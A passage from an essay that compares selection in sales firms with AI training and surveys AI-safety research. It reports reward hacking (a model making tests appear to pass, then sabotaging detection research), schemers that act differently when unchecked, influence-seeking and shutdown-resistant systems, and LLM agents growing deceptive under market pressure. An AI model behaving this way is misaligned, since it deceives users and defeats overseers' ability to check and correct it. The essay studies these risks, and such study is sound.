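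They also rewarded a model for short answers. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless it included a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't do this in their tests, even without a penalty. They think this is because it rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, so a trick that works only at one precise setting gets little reward, but they have not yet tested this directly. The same effect would not protect a sales firm from invented contracts, because anyone can invent one.

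### Slow selection as a check on fast learning

Branwen's essay describes systems that combine slow selection with fast learning. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of feedback for billions of decisions. Companies therefore also rely on faster signals, such as daily user numbers, and on people who can plan. These signals can mislead, but a company that follows them too far from what customers will pay for eventually fails. On this view, bankruptcy gives too little feedback to learn from efficiently, but it is a useful backstop because it is hard to cheat.

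DeepMind combined learning with selection in a population of 30 agents that played a capture-the-flag video game. Within each match, the agents learned quickly from points for events such as taking a flag. But an agent can collect points while its team loses, so DeepMind also selected agents, more slowly, by whether they won. It replaced weak agents with altered copies of better ones. The changes included how many points each event was worth, so selection affected what the agents learned from as well as which agents survived.

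The yearly firing rule makes a poor backstop of this kind because it uses the same contract count that earns salespeople commission and praise. It therefore cannot correct someone who has learned to game that count. Firing based on profit or repeat custom several years later would be a better check, though slower and noisier. Bankruptcy is slower still, and Branwen notes that a large company such as Sears may take decades to fail.

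### Pope's objection to evolutionary analogies

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI safety, rejects arguments that predict the results of AI training from human evolution. One such argument holds that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did once people could learn much faster than their genes changed. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the human leap to people starting to pass on even a little of what they had learned. A brain that makes two updates a second makes over a billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of that learning disappears at death, and evolution then makes one small change to the genes. If one part in 10,000 of the learning survived, he estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

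Pope argues that AI training does not waste learning on this scale, because developers use most of their computing power to update one large network directly. When researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, the inner loop did not use anything like a billion times more computation than the outer loop. He concludes that we can learn nothing about AI training from evolution unless the two share the mechanism that produced the result. He still thinks fast progress is possible, for example if AI systems speed up AI research.

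A firing rule looks more like evolution than like AI training by this test. At Pope's rate, an employee's brain makes about 63 million updates between yearly reviews, after which the firm decides only whether to keep her. If she leaves, most of what she has learned goes with her. A firm loses less learning than evolution does, because it keeps most of its people and they can teach newcomers, but the objection still applies to any direct argument from firing rules to AI training.

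AI developers select in a similar way when they train several versions of a model and release the best. Choosing among eight versions supplies 1.7 bits, but the chosen version keeps everything it learned. Most of the learning happens in the training updates before that choice. The closest counterpart to those updates in the sales firm is the way the salesperson shifts a little after each sale towards whichever pitch customers reward. She accumulates these changes whether or not the firm ever fires anyone. Pope also thinks that learning within a lifetime is a better guide to AI training than evolution, though he considers that a very low bar.

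## What does the comparison show about AI risk?

Writers on AI risk have used selection to support claims about how AI systems will behave, what will motivate them and which of them will spread. The claims about behaviour have the best support, partly because researchers can run selection on AI agents directly.

### Purposeful behaviour without a purpose

Some people propose building AI without goals of its own, for example as a collection of narrow services, to avoid a very capable system pursuing a goal in harmful ways. John Wentworth objects, using the argument of *Unconscious Economics*. Developers who keep whichever systems score best can end up with systems that behave as if they wanted the score, much as a sales firm can fill up with pushy people. He thinks the same problem would defeat attempts to train networks that never plan towards a goal, because training will still favour bad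 behaviour if it raises the score.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolated selection more cleanly than any of the studies of human workers. Each market held 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a market got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another charged them one unit for each token (a short word or part of a longer one) they wrote.

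When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The model was instructed to vary the text but had no information about the market. The agents were not told how the market paid them, had no memory and got no feedback, so neither incentives nor reinforcement could change what they did. In a third condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. The table shows averages over ten runs.

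| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent breaks even in the first market if it gets 80% of its answers right, and in the second if it uses 100 tokens per problem. The average agent in the second market was still losing 60 units a round at the end, so token use would probably have fallen further.

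Accuracy collapsed in the token market although wrong answers earned no more than right ones. Language models tend to get more sums right when they write out the working, and the correlation between accuracy and token use among agents in that market was 0.81. The market matches the case in the earlier formula, for a promotion score that mixes two traits, where performance has no weight. Each standard deviation of reduction in token use should therefore lower accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations.

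Accuracy also rose when agents left at random, so selection doesn't explain everything in the table. The rise may have happened because the rewriting tended to make instructions more elaborate, though Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out chance. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use go together there. The experiment therefore shows that selection can have unwanted side effects, but not how common they are.

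An outsider could predict the behaviour of the token market's agents well by assuming they wanted to save money and didn't care about being right. This supports Wentworth's view as long as conditions stay the same. But if the market began to fine wrong answers, the agents would be as stuck as the doorstep sellers after a ban. Selection gives less reason to expect new kinds of misbehaviour in new situations, unless it happens to favour systems that plan.

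The theory behind the argument is also underdeveloped, as Wentworth acknowledges. The main attempt to rebuild economics on selection is a 1982 book by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Wentworth finds its models poor because they apply only to firms and rely heavily on simulation. He thinks someone could build better ones.

### The motive behind a high score

Three salespeople might each sign 130 contracts a year, one out of loyalty to the firm, one out of ambition and one out of habit, and their manager would see the same count for each. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris made a similar point about AI systems with their behavioral selection model.

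The model is a diagram of causes and effects. It starts with a cognitive pattern, meaning some part of a system's thinking that drives its actions. In training, those actions have results, such as a finished task, and the results lead to a score. The score determines whether training strengthens the pattern, and so how much influence the pattern has on the system's behaviour after release. A pattern is fit if the actions it causes in training do a lot to bring about its own influence later. Three kinds of pattern can be fit in this sense:

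| Kind of pattern | What it aims for | A salesperson with a similar motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | A high score, or being selected, for its own sake | Wants the promotion |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that influence would help it reach | Wants the promotion in order to divert the firm's money later |
| Kludge | A patchwork of things that led to high scores in training | Has habits that please customers and managers |

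If all three score equally well, the covariance between motive and success is zero, so selection doesn't change their proportions, according to the Price equation. The result then depends on which motives were common beforehand and which ones training produces most easily. Small advantages could also decide the result, because AI training has so many steps. Suppose one motive is 1% more likely than its rivals to gain strength at each step, and the advantage compounds. Over the 800 updates of Karpathy's Pong player, that motive would grow nearly 3,000 times as much as its rivals. Over 50 years of annual promotions, it would grow only 1.6 times as much.

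The motives matter when circumstances change. If the firm sends all three kinds of salesperson to run distant offices with little supervision, the one who wanted promotion for its own sake looks for whatever headquarters now measures. The one with other plans starts to carry them out, and the one who acts from habit goes on selling as before. So evidence that an AI system games its tests doesn't by itself show how dangerous the system would be in other circumstances.

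Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people too readily assume a trained system will want reward. A reward changes a network by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. This can happen without the network representing the reward, let alone wanting it, just as a salesperson can drift towards a pushier pitch without caring about commission. So reward-seeking isn't automatic, but it may still be common, because a system that knows how its developers score it can do well by aiming at the score.

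An Anthropic experiment suggests that the same high-scoring behaviour can lead to quite different conduct elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end a program early in a way that made its tests appear to pass.

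Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage research on detecting such behaviour. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The score rewarded the same trick in both versions, so no one could have predicted the difference from the score alone.

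The behavioral selection model leaves out some influences that may matter more than selection. A system that can reflect on its motives may revise them. Systems that exchange messages, keep memories and continue learning after release may also pick up motives from one another, as people do from their culture. Jackall's managers are a reason to take this seriously, since they changed their habits of mind long after their firms had hired them.

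### Do systems that seek influence spread?

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how developers could create influence-seeking systems by accident. Developers search for systems that perform well. Some candidates may want influence, and these have a reason to perform well for as long as doing so brings them more of it. Many different goals make influence useful, so such systems could arise in many ways. They would also be hard to remove, because a test for them would favour those best at looking harmless.

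Careerists can rise through a management hierarchy in much the same way. In the earlier calculation, however, they rose quickly only when ordinary managers rewarded them too. The corresponding question for AI is whether the people who choose systems reward influence-seeking without noticing it.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI systems, because they vary, new ones build on old ones, and companies copy those that succeed. He expects competition to favour systems with weaker scruples. For example, a system ordered not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it. Systems that gain power or make themselves hard to switch off would also tend to last longer, whether or not they intended to. Hendrycks adds that AI could go through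 many generations during one human generation.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They agree that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs do too, and breeders have mostly made dogs friendlier. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they generally don't want selfish ones. Competition need not change that. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Boudry grants that it could be very dangerous to let superintelligent systems compete and reproduce in a truly Darwinian environment, and that companies in a race may be tempted to compromise on safety.

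The comparison with breeding assumes that buyers and developers can see what they are selecting. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Passengers hear about plane crashes, but a customer may never find out that an AI system misled her. Breeding can also have side effects. In Pilgrim's experiment, the human designers of the token market set a price on one trait and lost another.

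### What audiences reward

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a language model learns from customers' choices, using two models with eight billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama. For each of 1,024 products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitch and discarded the loser. They did the same with campaign messages and simulated voters, and with social media posts and simulated users. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

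Choosing the better of two pitches is mild selection. By the earlier formula it amounts to 0.28 bits, about twice as much as keeping the top 90% of a workforce. But training repeated this choice for 1,024 products, and the network kept what it learned.

A separate language model then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and news events for falsehoods. The table gives the percentage it flagged.

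| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 6.6 |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. The paper's most striking figure is a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, under a second training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. In sales, Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under the first method amounts to about five more misleading pitches in 1,024.

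The sales figures are also little evidence that dishonesty won customers. After training, Llama's pitches beat its old ones in 56% of comparisons, but only about one more pitch in 1,000 misrepresented the product, so nearly all the gain must have come from something else. Qwen's pitches became less honest but hardly more successful.

El and Zou checked their results with a second set of simulated people, described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in campaigns rose again. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Real people also preferred a trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices. Pleasing an audience can therefore make a model less truthful, but in these tests the effect was mostly small and depended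 on the audience.

Agents can also become more deceptive by adapting individually, with no selection among them. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts from a client who could not check their claims. Each agent reviewed how a session had gone and rewrote its own instructions to do better. With permission to deceive, one model increased its share of bids won from 12% to 56% and lied more often.

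Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that no rare alternative can displace. Their agents rewrote their instructions only once, which is too little to show stability. Before any rewriting, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% or more of single-round bidding sessions, even without permission to deceive. Competition made this existing deception more effective.

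### Are corporations already misaligned AI?

Some writers think that corporations already show what a misaligned AI would do. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes corporations as AI systems with people as their components, and suggests that their goals can diverge from those of their members. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done both great damage and great good. Some people who accept the comparison want much tighter control of corporations, while others conclude that AI cannot be so dangerous if humanity has prospered alongside corporations for centuries.

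Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, argues that the comparison cannot support either lesson, because corporations are weak optimisers. They far outperform individuals only when they can divide the work. Boeing can divide the design of an airliner among many engineers, and no single engineer could design one as good. Strategy is harder to divide. A company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at Go in 2010 than pick its strongest player. Adding people also doesn't make a company think faster.

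Asking more people for ideas and choosing the best one has the same diminishing returns as choosing from more job applicants. It helps only if someone in charge recognises the best idea.

The members of a corporation also have conflicting interests. An executive may pass up a crime that would profit the company because she could go to prison for it. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people, who might balk at a plan that would destroy them too. The evidence on promotion and firing is consistent with this, since turnover, noise and office politics all limit how far a firm can shift its workforce towards a measured objective.

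Wells Fargo nevertheless shows that a company can harm its customers in pursuit of a number while some of its staff object. Corporate history is good evidence that a badly chosen measure can do damage, but much weaker evidence of how much damage a far stronger optimiser would do, because many of the limits on corporations come from the people who work in them.

### Firms that can copy their workers

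Those limits would weaken in a firm with AI workers. In 2016, Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* discussed automating corporations themselves, as well as the jobs inside them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this further in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), which argues that people overlook the advantages AI workers would have as a group. A firm could copy its best worker, with everything that worker had learned on the job, as many times as it had computers to run the copies. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together.

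Copying removes the hiring ceiling that limits the sales firm. The table shows what a firm of 1,000 gains in one step if its scores have an accuracy of 0.7.

| What the firm does | Gain in the average lasting trait |
|---|---|
| Replaces the lowest 10% with ordinary recruits | 0.12σ |
| Replaces the lowest 10% with copies of the top 10% | 0.25σ |
| Replaces everyone with copies of the top scorer | 2.3σ |

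The last gain is nearly four times the maximum of 0.6σ for a human firm that fires 10% of its workers a year and loses another 10%. It could be larger, because a firm can give an AI worker the same task many times and average out the luck in its score. With a perfectly accurate score, copying the top scorer would gain 3.2σ.

After that, every worker is the same, so selection can have no further effect until the firm creates new variety. Pilgrim and colleagues did this by having a language model rewrite instructions. Their token market replaced about a tenth of its agents each round, the same share as the sales firm fires each year, and accuracy collapsed before the population had turned over more than about two and a half times. A human firm that replaced a fifth of its staff each year would take over 12 years to reach that much turnover. Copyable workers therefore meet Yudkowsky's conditions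 for cumulative selection much more closely than salespeople do, because they pass on their traits accurately and can go through many generations quickly.

Copying the top scorer also spreads its other traits. If a firm fills every post with copies of one worker, that worker's attitude to legal risk becomes the whole firm's, whereas the attitudes of ten people promoted for their sales would partly average out.

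Copying the top scorer can also spread gaming. In the earlier example, ten of the firm's 1,000 salespeople invented 60 contracts a year each, and the top scorer was almost certainly one of them. A firm with human staff that promoted the top scorer would put one faker in charge of a team. A firm that replaced its staff with copies of the top scorer would go from 600 invented contracts a year to 60,000. Genuine sales would rise too, because each copy would sign about 15 more genuine contracts than the average worker had.

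An AI-staffed firm might depend less on such counts. Firms judge salespeople by the number of contracts partly because no manager can listen to every conversation. Patel imagines a central AI manager with enormous computing power that could follow the firm's work in far more detail than a human chief executive could. Such a manager could notice that a contract was fake before it counted towards anyone's score, though the firm would then have to trust the manager.

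Copies would also lack the variety that now gives companies some protection from their own plans. Some Wells Fargo employees, for instance, refused to open fake accounts. Copies of one worker would probably all agree to invent contracts or all refuse, whereas no human firm can count on its whole staff refusing. Thoroughly checking one copy can stand in for checking them all, provided that the worker behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A schemer would behave differently when unchecked, and this would not show in its score.
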